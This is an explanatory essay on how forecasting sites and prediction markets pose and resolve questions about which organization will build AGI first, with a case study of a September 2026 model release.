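# Forecasts of which organization will build AGI first

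## Finding the questions and understanding the numbers they show

Several forecasting websites let users forecast which organization will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and publish a probability for each candidate. The simplest version of this question is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), number 39058 on a site where anyone with an account can submit forecasts. On 7 June 2026 its leading answer was Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, at 33.1%, with 78 people forecasting. That figure comes from the sidebar of another question, Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*. By 26 October the number of forecasters had risen to 98, according to Metaculus' list of AGI questions.

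The AGI questions share a loose definition of AGI as an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Nobody has a settled test for that, so each question has its own. A few questions are instead about transformative AI, which is defined by the size of its effect on the world, usually one comparable to the industrial revolution, rather than by its abilities. A system could have that effect without matching people at everything, so a forecast about one does not automatically apply to the other.

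A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide which answer counts as correct. The question "resolves" when the platform applies those rules and declares an answer. On Metaculus, only these criteria determine the answer, and the background text is there to inform forecasters. Titles can mislead, and the title of one market below does not match its rules at all.

### How Metaculus arrives at a percentage

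Metaculus is not a market. Its users buy no shares and stake no money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. They can win a place on an accuracy leaderboard, a medal or a tournament prize, and many seem to forecast because they like being right. Users enter a probability for each answer, which Metaculus restricts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Question 39058 is multiple choice, so each user's probabilities must add up to 100%. Metaculus launched this format with a button that spreads any leftover probability across the answers in proportion.

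The site then combines the individual forecasts into a single one, the community prediction. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the procedure. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast and, by default, leaves out bots. It numbers the remaining forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. The community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight above it and half below. A single extreme forecast hardly moves a median but can shift an average considerably.

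Under those weights, the newest twelve of 98 standing forecasts hold half of the total weight, so twelve recent forecasters who agreed could set the community prediction even if the other 86 disagreed. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that about √N people have to forecast or update before the community prediction on a question with N forecasters changes substantially, or about ten people here. Twenty people joined question 39058 between 7 June and 26 October 2026. If every forecast is still standing, those made after 7 June held at least about 70% of the weight by late October, so the June figure for Alphabet is a poor guide to the October one.

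The published percentages for a multiple-choice question have to add up to 100, so the medians must be rescaled if they do not. Suppose three equally weighted forecasters divide 100% among three laboratories as 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60. The medians for the three laboratories are 30, 30 and 10, which add up to 70. Proportional rescaling would give 43, 43 and 14. A laboratory's published percentage can therefore be higher than the median estimate for it, or lower if the medians add up to more than 100.

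Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it or changes the setting. Question 39058 runs for fifty years, so under the default a forecast stands for about five years and none will expire before August 2030. The site's older questions about kinds of organization run for eighteen years, so forecasts on them expire after about 22 months. Recency weighting reduces the influence of old forecasts more than expiry does.

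Metaculus scores forecasters by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the answer that came true, so their best policy is to report what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the roll of a fair die. If the score were simply the probability placed on the actual result, someone who put the chance of a six at 5% would average 0.80, while someone who honestly said 17% would average only 0.72. With the logarithm, the honest forecaster scores higher, averaging −0.45 to the exaggerator's −0.54.

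The site rescales this into a baseline score, which is 0 for a forecast spread evenly across all the answers and 100 for a perfect forecast. With N answers and a probability p on the correct one, the baseline score is 100 × (1 + ln p / ln N). The site also reports a peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's.

Question 39058 had six possible answers in June 2026, so a forecaster who put 33.1% on the eventual winner would earn a baseline score of 38. But Metaculus averages scores over the scheduled life of a question, and scores the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero. On 26 October 2026, the median date on its main AGI question was 8 November 2030. If question 39058 resolved on that day, it would have run for about a tenth of its fifty years, and the score would fall from 38 to 4. Without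 this rule, forecasters could raise their scores by favouring outcomes that can resolve early, but the rule leaves little reward for keeping a forecast on this question up to date.

### How a market arrives at a price

Traders on a prediction market buy shares rather than submit probabilities. A share pays 1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and readers take its price as a probability, so a price of 0.35 implies a 35% chance. Someone who thinks the true chance is 50% expects to gain by buying at 0.35, and the purchase pushes the price up. The price settles when nobody with money available thinks another trade is worth making, so it can differ somewhat from the traders' average opinion.

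Kalshi and Polymarket, which The Information describes as the two biggest prediction markets, use real money. Their traders deal with each other through an order book, a public list of open offers. A trader who will pay 12 cents for a Yes share can be matched with one who will pay 88 cents for a No share. Together they put up the dollar that one of them will collect, and the implied probability of Yes is 12%. When few people trade, the order book shows only part of what traders think. Hassoun, in a university thesis on forecasting and prediction markets, notes that traders with moderate beliefs often leave no visible order in such markets.

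Manifold uses play money called mana (written Ṁ), which has no cash value. A small market may go days without two traders wanting opposite sides of the same bet, so Manifold provides an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to take the other side at a price it computes by formula. Manifold's *Maniswap* describes the basic version. For each answer, the program holds a pool of y Yes shares and n No shares, and the displayed probability is n / (y + n). When a trader bets on Yes, the program converts each unit of mana into one Yes share and one No share, which it can always do because exactly one of the two will pay Ṁ1. It adds both to the pool, then gives the trader enough Yes shares to return the product y × n to its previous value.

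A small trade shows how far this can move a price. The Manifold user Eliza, in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), gives the pools for a market with three answers and a starting subsidy of Ṁ1,000. An answer at 10% has 1,060.7 Yes shares and 117.9 No shares in its pool, with a product of about 125,000. Suppose a trader bets Ṁ50 on Yes:

- The program adds 50 shares to each side, which makes 1,110.7 Yes and 167.9 No.
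- To restore the product, the Yes side must fall to 744.8, so the trader receives about 366 Yes shares, at an average price of roughly Ṁ0.14.
- The displayed probability becomes 167.9 / (744.8 + 167.9), or 18.4%.

Manifold then adjusts all the answers so that they add up to 100% again, which reverses part of the rise. Even so, one person has moved a candidate's probability a long way with Ṁ50, a twentieth of what Manifold offers new users. By Eliza's figures, if the market had a further Ṁ1,000 of subsidy, the same bet would move the answer to 15.7% before the adjustment.

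Liquidity, the capital available to trade against, makes a price harder to move with a modest bet, and Manifold tells its users that markets with more of it are typically more trustworthy. Often the only figure displayed is volume, the total that people have traded so far. Past trades on a yes/no market don't add liquidity, as Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains, so the price can still jump on a modest bet even when volume is high. Manifold also doesn't add mana to a multiple-choice market when new traders arrive. Adding it by hand is inefficient. In Eliza's example, an extra Ṁ1,000 raises the value of the pool by only Ṁ377, because the software discards shares that don't fit the current prices. Manifold's first-builder market is multiple choice, so all of this applies to it.

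### Three kinds of question

**First-builder questions** have organizations as their answers. Besides question 39058 on Metaculus, the main one is Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*. Its answers are five named technology companies or groups, "another specific company", a government or coalition of governments, and a category for universities, non-profit organizations and independent researchers. The Metaculus question has a single "Other" option for every organization it doesn't list. The two also have different rules for what happens if AGI does not arrive in time. Manifold's market closes at the end of 2029, and if AGI has not arrived by then, the organization that has made the most progress wins.

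The latest available trader count for the Manifold market is 60, from a November 2025 preview copy of Manifold's website rather than the live page. A preview copy from April 2025 had 51, so the market gained only nine traders in seven months, though growth may have picked up since. Anyone quoting the market can check the current count by searching for its title on Manifold. The Information mentions two separate Manifold markets with Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first, so at least one other market of this kind exists.

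**Organization-type questions** are about what kind of organization will build AGI first. Metaculus has four yes/no questions that begin *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) and end with "be part of" a for-profit corporation, a government project, a university or a non-profit corporation. Three of them are numbered 8324, 8326 and 8327 in their page addresses. Metaculus opened the government and for-profit versions on the same day. The university version, by the user MaxR, had 92 forecasters in about October 2024.

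A later Metaculus question, number 20412, covers six kinds of organization and replaces AGI with transformative AI: *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). It is what Metaculus calls a question group, a set of separate yes/no questions on one page, though it looks like a multiple-choice question. The answers therefore don't have to add up to 100%, and in one copy they add up to 106%. The four older questions are also separate, and their answers added up to 113% in about October 2024. Converting these numbers into shares of a whole requires dividing each one by the total for its set, which lowers the figure for a for-profit company in the six-way question from 76% to 72%.

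A related Manifold question, *Will AGI come from a company*, is about companies whose main product is access to a model through an API, which lets other firms' software use the model. OpenAI, Google Gemini and Anthropic count as such companies, but Apple and Tesla do not. A Yes would narrow the field to a handful of laboratories without identifying which one.

**Announcement markets** pay out if a company says it has achieved AGI, whether or not it has. Polymarket has one on OpenAI. According to *Forecasting AGI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, it pays if the company or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence". The essay adds that OpenAI might make such an announcement to promote its technology, and that even a correctly priced market would then overstate the chance that OpenAI actually achieves AGI. That seems right, and the overstatement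 could be large.

Kalshi's market covers any company. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, which resells the market, publishes its rules in *When will any company achieve AGI?*. A company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI; "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. The possible answers are deadlines, not companies, so the prices don't show which company traders expect to make that statement first.

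The title of Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* is misleading. The market resolves Yes if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030 and No if neither does. Its percentage is therefore the chance of an announcement from either country, though a reader would naturally take it as the chance that one beats the other. Three people had traded on it.

Announcement questions do have the practical advantage that they can be resolved. Metaculus has already resolved two as No: whether a major laboratory would claim AGI in 2025, and whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that it was AGI.

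The table gives the dates and turnout for each question. A dash means that the platform or the available copy has no figure. The Polymarket numbers come from an outside tracker.

| Kind | Question | Platform | Opened | Closes | Options | Participants | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-builder | Who will develop the first AGI? (39058) | Metaculus | 7 Aug 2025 | 31 Dec 2075 | 6 | 98 (26 Oct 2026) | none: no stakes |
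| First-builder | First to reveal human-level AGI | Manifold, preview copy | by Apr 2025 | end of 2029 | 8 | 60 (Nov 2025) | Ṁ4,670 |
| Organization-type | For-profit corporation | Metaculus | 5 Nov 2021 | 31 Dec 2039 | Yes/No | 129 (26 Oct 2026) | none: no stakes |
| Organization-type | Government project | Metaculus | 5 Nov 2021 | 31 Dec 2039 | Yes/No | 97 (26 Oct 2026) | none: no stakes |
| Organization-type | University | MaxR, on Metaculus | – | – | Yes/No | 92 (about Oct 2024) | none: no stakes |
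| Organization-type | Non-profit corporation | Metaculus | – | – | Yes/No | – | none: no stakes |
| Organization-type | Transformative AI, six kinds of body (20412) | Metaculus | 9 Dec 2023 | 1 Jan 2100 | 6, as a group | – | none: no stakes |
| Organization-type | Company selling a model over an API | Manifold, preview copy | – | 2040 | Yes/No | 88 (undated) | Ṁ57,000 |
| Announcement | OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket | – | 31 Dec 2026 | Yes/No | 504 (June 2026) | $78,000 |
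| Announcement | Any company announces AGI | Kalshi, via Solflare | – | before 1 Jan 2029, 2030 or 2031 | Yes/No for each deadline | – | – |
| Announcement | China or the US announces AGI | Manifold, copy | – | end of 2030 | Yes/No | 3 (undated) | Ṁ39 |

The only real-money markets in the table are on announcements. The first-builder questions use unpaid forecasts or play money, and few people answer them, even compared with other unpaid forecasting questions. On 26 October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast on Metaculus' main question about when AGI will arrive, but only 98 had forecast on who will build it. Question 39058 is new, but that explains little of the gap, because the for-profit question has been open since November 2021 and has drawn only 129 people. By Metaculus' rule of thumb, about ten forecasters could noticeably shift the odds on Alphabet, OpenAI or Anthropic by changing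 their minds, compared with about 44 for the arrival date.

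## Checking what would count as AGI

Before a platform can name the first builder of AGI, someone has to decide that a particular system is AGI, and the platforms do this in very different ways. Metaculus' main AGI question requires a system to complete four demonstrations, while Kalshi requires only a statement from a company. The same system could therefore resolve one question in its builder's favor and leave another open for years. This nearly happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president welcomed journalists to "the AGI era".

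### Metaculus' four demonstrations

Metaculus' question about when AGI will arrive is number 5121. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* has a copy of its resolution criteria from February 2026. A "single unified software system" has to be able to do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Judges exchange text, images and audio files with the system and with human participants, and try to work out which is the machine. Their instructions are to ask difficult questions that favour the humans.
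- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, once someone has given it suitable robotic hardware.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one attempt at each.

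The 90% mark for APPS comes from the Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copied an older version of the Metaculus criteria. That version also required a score of at least 75% in every MMLU subject. Metaculus had dropped this condition by February 2026, so a system can now score below 75% in a few subjects if its average is high enough.

Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. The criteria don't specify a pass mark or the number of judges, so the administrators have a lot of discretion. The Turing test and the model car assembly task each require only one successful demonstration.

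A system could pass all four of these tests without being general. MMLU and APPS are public, and *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that AI teams end up tuning their models to published test sets, at least indirectly, and that a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. Requiring one system to do all four tasks gives some protection, since a program built to assemble model cars would not normally pass for a person in a two-hour conversation. But a system might do all four and still be unable to run a project for a month.

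The opposite mistake, excluding a system that should count, seems more likely. A system could do every kind of office and scientific work and still not count because nobody had connected it to a robot that could build the Ferrari. It might also fail the Turing test for reasons unrelated to intelligence, since judges could identify many commercial models by asking for something their makers trained them to refuse. If OpenAI built a fully capable system in 2028 without connecting it to a robot, and Alphabet's system completed all four tasks in 2030, Alphabet would be counted as first under these criteria.

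It is unclear whether Metaculus question 39058, which asks who will build AGI first, uses these criteria, because public copies show its answers and dates but no resolution criteria. It is worth checking the live page, especially for the robotics condition, before relying on the question's percentages. If that condition applies, some of Alphabet's lead might reflect its long record in robotics rather than an expectation that it will be the first to match human intellect.

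At least one Manifold user suspects that the four demonstrations are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will be judged once question 5121 resolves. The market resolves No if its creator is comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and Yes if that seems absurd. In intermediate cases, the creator may cancel the market or settle it at a percentage, probably by polling a couple of AI safety researchers. The rough standard is whether anything beyond scale and resources stops the system from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war.

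An undated copy of this market is at 76%, but this is very weak evidence against Metaculus' test because only seven people had traded, for a total of Ṁ77. The market also relies on one person's judgment of what is absurd, instead of a test with detailed conditions.

### Performance in remote jobs

In Manifold's market on the first organization to reveal human-level AGI, a system must perform at least as well as human professionals in 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. It is compared with workers earning up to the median salary for each job, so it only has to match ordinary practitioners. The market's creator left robots and Turing tests out of the criteria.

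The creator describes three jobs at length. A system working as a software developer, for example, must ask sensible clarifying questions, work with large existing codebases and fix bugs with little guidance. One working as a computational biologist must be able to design simulated experiments and write papers that would pass peer review. A system does not qualify if it consistently makes critical errors that a competent professional would avoid, even if it excels elsewhere. It also should not need specially formatted instructions.

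This standard is closer to what most people mean by AGI than the Metaculus criteria are, but it is much harder to check. There is no agreed list of remote jobs to test a system on, and under the rules, "a degree of judgment may be needed". The creator would have to weigh scattered evidence from some occupations and guess about the rest.

If there is widespread consensus among AI researchers that somebody has achieved AGI, that consensus takes precedence over the jobs test and could make it unnecessary. The rules don't provide for a consensus that a system is *not* AGI, and they don't specify how many researchers make a consensus or how anyone would measure it. Agreement could take years to form. By then several laboratories might have comparable systems, and the creator would have to work out which of them had achieved AGI first.

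The winner must also reveal its system through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. If a laboratory built AGI and used it only internally, the market could resolve in favor of a competitor that built it later but revealed it. Laboratories already withhold some capabilities from the public. OpenAI, for example, restricts Astra's most dangerous cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of vetted users, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

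### A company's own statement

The announcement markets on Kalshi and Polymarket test only what a company is willing to say in public.

Kalshi's market on any company has the strictest wording. The company must make an official statement using one of the explicit phrases that the rules require. According to Solflare's copy of the rules, the sources that can confirm this include the company itself, US securities filings and about twenty news organizations. A private company qualifies only if at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its finances or corporate profile. The contract closes early if a qualifying announcement comes, according to Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets. Such an announcement would therefore end the market even if the claim were false, and a company that later built AGI would not change the result.

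Kalshi also has a contract on OpenAI alone, with much shorter rules. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, OpenAI must announce by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. The outcome is "verified from OpenAI", so the company is the only source for settling a bet about itself.

Polymarket's contract also accepts a statement from an official OpenAI representative. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the contract as having multiple sources and no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Polymarket settles the contract through UMA, a system in which an approved user proposes an answer. The answer stands unless someone disputes it, and holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on disputes.

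Such votes can go wrong even when the event is simple. *When prediction markets fail*, from a16z crypto, an investment firm's cryptocurrency arm, describes a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Traders bet more than $200 million. He then appeared in what the BBC and other outlets called a suit, and the market initially resolved Yes, but token holders disputed this and the answer changed to No. People disagreed even though everyone could see the clothes, and they would have much more to argue about if the question were whether an executive had "announced" AGI.

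### Personal judgment, a conversation and a score

In another Manifold market, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* (43 traders), the creator decides the outcome by personally judging the models each company makes accessible. This measures who seems to be ahead rather than who will build AGI first. It also favours companies that release their best work, because a model the creator cannot use counts only if there is reliable information about what it can do.

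Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling* defines AGI as a single model that can solve any "Human-complete task". One trader searched for the term and found an offhand mention in a forum post and a blog post from 2016, neither of which gave a usable definition. The trader also asked whether the definition was meant to exclude Claude Opus 4.6, which already existed.

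The Manifold market *AGI When?* has one condition, that an AI pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. According to explanatory text the market borrows from Metaculus, passing would require knowledge, common sense, reasoning and "a high level of skill at deception". Such a test can cover any subject that comes up in conversation, which no fixed exam can do. But it rewards imitation, so a general system trained to be honest about being a machine would fail. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls the Turing test defunct.

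The most carefully specified alternative is a score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues and used in the Manifold market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*. It measures systems against the cognitive ability of a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted categories, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. For this market, AGI arrives when outside customers get access to a system that scores above 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues, or a third party using comparable methods, must produce the score within six months of the release.

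This test is demanding because each category is worth an equal 10 points. A system that scores above 95% has lost fewer than 5 points in total, so it must have earned more than half of the points in every category. A system that excels at mathematics but can't learn anything lasting would fail. The score does not cover physical skills and, according to the paper, doesn't directly predict how much work a system could automate, so a system could pass and still fail Manifold's jobs test. The release condition could also produce the wrong winner, because a system that its builder never sells cannot count.

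### GPT-6 Astra under each set of rules

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* quotes him as adding that "it might be about this model". The same article reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI a very poorly defined term days earlier.

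When journalists asked Brockman whether he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, he answered that for him personally, "I do think we're there". The Israeli news site ynet reports the exchange in *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, and Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* gives his words in English. But when they asked whether OpenAI was now officially declaring AGI, he avoided the question and said that AGI was not a clearly bounded threshold, according to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*. Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials.

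Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" without defining AGI. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that, whichever model one took as the start, the industry was "now moving into the AGI era", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

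The strongest evidence for these claims was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organization ARC Prize. It puts a system into small game-like environments, where the system has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People solve essentially all of them. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company and discards the model's reasoning after each move. It scored 99.9% with a harness that let it keep that reasoning, much as a person would remember what they had just tried. According to Business Standard, ARC Prize did not regard the result as proof of AGI, because the test environments, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

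Neither score settles any of the AGI questions, since none of them uses ARC-AGI-3. The harness would still matter when deciding what counts as "the system". Question 5121 is about a software system, which would presumably include software that preserves the model's reasoning. The creator of Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was inclined to count only fairly plain language models, but Astra is above 50% on either harness, so the choice makes no difference there. That market had 22 traders. It uses a public leaderboard as its source and is much easier to settle than the AGI questions.

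The table sets the events of September 2026 against each set of rules.

| Question | What would settle it | Where Astra stood |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 5121 | One system completes all four demonstrations | Not met; still open on 26 October 2026 |
| Manifold, first to reveal | 95% of remote jobs, or researchers' consensus | Neither shown |
| Kalshi, any company | Explicit official statement that the company has achieved AGI | Brockman's and Huang's words appear to fall short |
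| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | No formal claim in the launch materials |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or a representative announces that it has created AGI | Arguable; bettors were still pricing it on 7 September |
| Manifold, Hendrycks score | Score above 95% within six months of release | Scorers have until about 3 March 2027 |
| Manifold, *AGI When?* | High-quality adversarial Turing test | No known test of Astra |
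| Manifold, "Human-complete" | Solving any such task | Impossible to say without a definition |
| Manifold, Metaculus test too weak | Creator's judgment after 5121 resolves | Waiting for 5121 |

Astra was furthest from meeting the Metaculus criteria. They require a system to assemble a model car, but in the launch demonstrations that reporters described, Astra worked only on a computer, formatting a contract, building a 3D game and laying out a circuit board. Its MMLU score was probably not an obstacle, since Octagon AI puts the scores of the best models of 2026 above 90%.

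The evidence on Manifold's jobs test is indirect. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with many steps. These scores are not percentages of jobs, but it is hard to see how they could support a claim that Astra can do 95% of remote jobs. OpenAI has a closer measure, GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches points out that the company published no GDPval score for Astra in its announcement or the accompanying safety document. There was also no consensus among researchers that Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry's claims, said that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his definition.

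Astra would probably have fallen short on the Hendrycks score because of its memory. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, notes that what Astra learned during the ARC test "dies with the run". If Astra earned nothing for storing new long-term memories, it could score at most 90%.

The announcement markets were much closer. Huang's post doesn't appear to qualify for Kalshi's any-company market, because he did not say that Nvidia had achieved AGI and he doesn't speak for OpenAI. He came closer in March 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI". "Achieved" is one of the verbs in Kalshi's rules, but "we" could mean the whole industry, and Huang was responding to Fridman's definition of AGI, an AI that could build a technology company worth a billion dollars. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO,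 but his own examples suggest otherwise*, adds that Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Kalshi's contract was still trading in April, so the remark evidently did not settle it.

Polymarket's contract is the hardest to judge. Brockman is surely an official representative, and he said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, read this as a claim that Astra qualifies. But Brockman presented it as a personal view and declined to make it official. No seems the better reading, though a trader holding Yes shares could have made a reasonable case to UMA's voters.

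Polymarket had not paid out by 7 September, when bettors were still betting on an OpenAI announcement, according to the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026). Press coverage of the episode mentions no market resolving because of it and no trader filing a dispute.

### The 2025 question that resolved No

One of the two announcement questions that Metaculus has resolved as No was whether a major laboratory would claim AGI in 2025. RyanBeck (2024) opened the question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*, on 20 December 2024. By late November 2025 it had 371 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%. Metaculus ran a copy, also titled *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*, in a forecasting tournament. The copy had 107 forecasters and also resolved as No.

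The 2025 question about claims resolved on schedule and the forecasters were right, whereas Question 5121 has been open for years. A question about claims can therefore work, but this one worked partly because no statement in 2025 forced Metaculus to decide what counted as a claim. The same question about 2026 would have been much harder to settle, because "claim" is looser than Kalshi's "officially announces" and Brockman's answer at the briefing might well satisfy it. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence that announcement questions will resolve cleanly when laboratories are closer to AGI.

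### Are imperfect tests still informative?

The case for the tests is that they only have to rank the contenders correctly, which is easier than identifying when AGI arrives. A test that triggers a year too early still gives the right answer if the same laboratory leads throughout that year. Even the robotics condition would do no harm if the leader in general intelligence also led in robotics, or could catch up there before anyone else passed the test. This defence weakens if laboratories overtake each other every few months.

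Forecasters may also pay little attention to the resolution rules. If most of them read "first AGI" and picture a system that can do nearly everything people do, their percentages reflect that ordinary idea, even when the official test is poor. The percentages would then be more useful to a reader but less accurate as a forecast of how the question will resolve. There is no good evidence on how many forecasters read the rules.

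The case against begins with the disagreement over whether Astra is AGI. Forrester's analysts declared that AGI had arrived, under three criteria they had published in August 2025, although they thought Astra barely met two of them. Marcus said that it fell well short. Both were judging the same model on largely the same results, so they disagreed mostly because their definitions differed. Forrester complains that several of Marcus' ten requirements describe superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped develop the Hendrycks definition before turning to a different list.

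Definitions can also change while a question is open. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a different test, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 the two companies amended their deal so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on reaching AGI, and Brockman said in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The Hendrycks market lists, among its events, an OpenAI announcement of AGI "in the manner legally relevant for its agreement with Microsoft", which may no longer be possible. Seven people had traded on that market, and this event stood at 24% in an undated copy.

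Traders who expect an arbitrary ruling will bet on the ruling rather than on the event itself. a16z crypto describes the resulting price as a murky mix of the chance of the event and beliefs about how the market will be resolved. On Polymarket in September, a trader could have been certain of what Brockman said and that Astra was not AGI, and still not have known what to pay for a Yes share.

The effect of these errors on a forecast depends on whether they favour one laboratory. Suppose the rules for deciding who built AGI first work as intended 80% of the time and pick a winner for a bad reason the other 20%. Metaculus gave OpenAI a 21.6% chance on 7 June 2026, with 78 forecasters. If OpenAI would win a tenth of the bad decisions, they account for 2 points of the 21.6, and its chance when the rules work is 19.6 / 0.8, or 24.5%. If it would win half of the same 20%, because it is the laboratory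 most willing to announce AGI, they account for 10 points, and its chance when the rules work is 11.6 / 0.8, or 14.5%.

Bad tests make some first-builder questions meaningless, though this doesn't seem true in general. The market on "Human-complete" tasks is meaningless because nobody can tell what the winning system would have to do. For other questions, a reader can ask which laboratory the rules would favour if they went wrong. A robotics condition helps companies that build robots, a release condition hurts companies that keep their best systems private, and an announcement rule favours the company most willing to claim it has built AGI.

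## Deciding who would get the credit for being first

Even with an agreed test for AGI, a question about who will build it first needs rules for what "first" means and who gets the credit. A system has several dates that could count, and the leading laboratories share investors, hardware and sometimes staff. The two rules are worth checking separately, because a question can be precise about one and vague about the other. Manifold's market on the first organization to reveal human-level AGI has unusually detailed rules on both, although its creator wrote them before the corporate changes of 2026.

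### Four possible dates

A laboratory finishes training a system, starts using it internally and later shows it to outsiders. At some point researchers may come to agree that it is AGI. Months can separate these events, and laboratories don't all hurry the same ones. Suppose that two invented laboratories, A and B, each build a system that turns out to be AGI:

| Event | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | First |
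|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes training | March 2028 | May 2028 | A |
| Starts using the system for its own work | August 2028 | June 2028 | B |
| Shows the system publicly | October 2028 | January 2029 | A |
| Researchers agree that it is AGI | September 2029 | June 2029 | B |

A spends five months on safety tests before its staff can use the system, while B starts using its system almost immediately. A then gives the first public demonstration but lets few outsiders try the system, so researchers take almost a year to accept it. B goes public later but lets anyone test its system, which convinces people faster. The winner changes with every row, though both systems could be equally good.

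The training date is the hardest for outsiders to check. Usually only the company knows it, and training may not have a clear end, because the company can keep improving a model for months after the main run.

Metaculus asks who will "develop" the first AGI. On an ordinary reading, that favors A, which had a working system in March 2028, but this is only a guess without the resolution criteria. For its question about the arrival date, Metaculus requires a system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the last of the three to happen sets the date. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* similarly requires somebody to create AGI and announce it publicly before the deadline.

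An organization can announce AGI well before there is any evidence of it, or never announce it at all. Some rules require only an explicit claim, as in a Manifold market with an option on xAI announcing AGI before 2027. Under such a rule, B could win by claiming AGI in September 2028, four months before it showed anyone its system.

In Manifold's first-to-reveal market, A would win if its demonstration in October 2028 counted as verifiable evidence. If the market's creator decided that outsiders had seen too little to verify anything, B would win with its more open release in January.

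### Near-ties, secret systems and later re-dating

Two laboratories could finish within weeks of each other. If each were equally likely to reveal AGI in any week of a two-year period, independently of the other, the chance of both doing so within four weeks would be about 7.5%. The real chance is probably higher, because there are more than two contenders and a company can bring its launch forward when a competitor announces one. Four weeks is also a short time to check whether a system can do 95% of remote jobs.

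The first-to-reveal market has no rule for breaking ties between unrelated companies. Its order of preference among answers applies only to collaborations and mergers. If the creator extended that order to ties, OpenAI/Microsoft would benefit because it comes first.

Other platforms do write tie-break rules. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* gives a tie to the model with the lower cost per task and, if that doesn't settle it, to the organization listed first. The list was alphabetical, apart from "Another organization" at the end, so Anthropic came first. Tie-break rules work for a competition because two scores can be exactly equal. With AGI, a disagreement about which dates to compare is more likely than an exact tie.

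Under a rule that credits the first organization to reveal AGI, an organization that kept an earlier system secret loses even if it can prove the system's age. Suppose B responded to A's demonstration the next day by publishing records of its own system's work since June. B would still be second to reveal, though it would have a reasonable claim under a question that counted internal use. In November 2025, 60 traders gave governments a 9% chance of revealing AGI first. The chance that a government builds it first could be higher, because government projects seem especially likely to stay secret.

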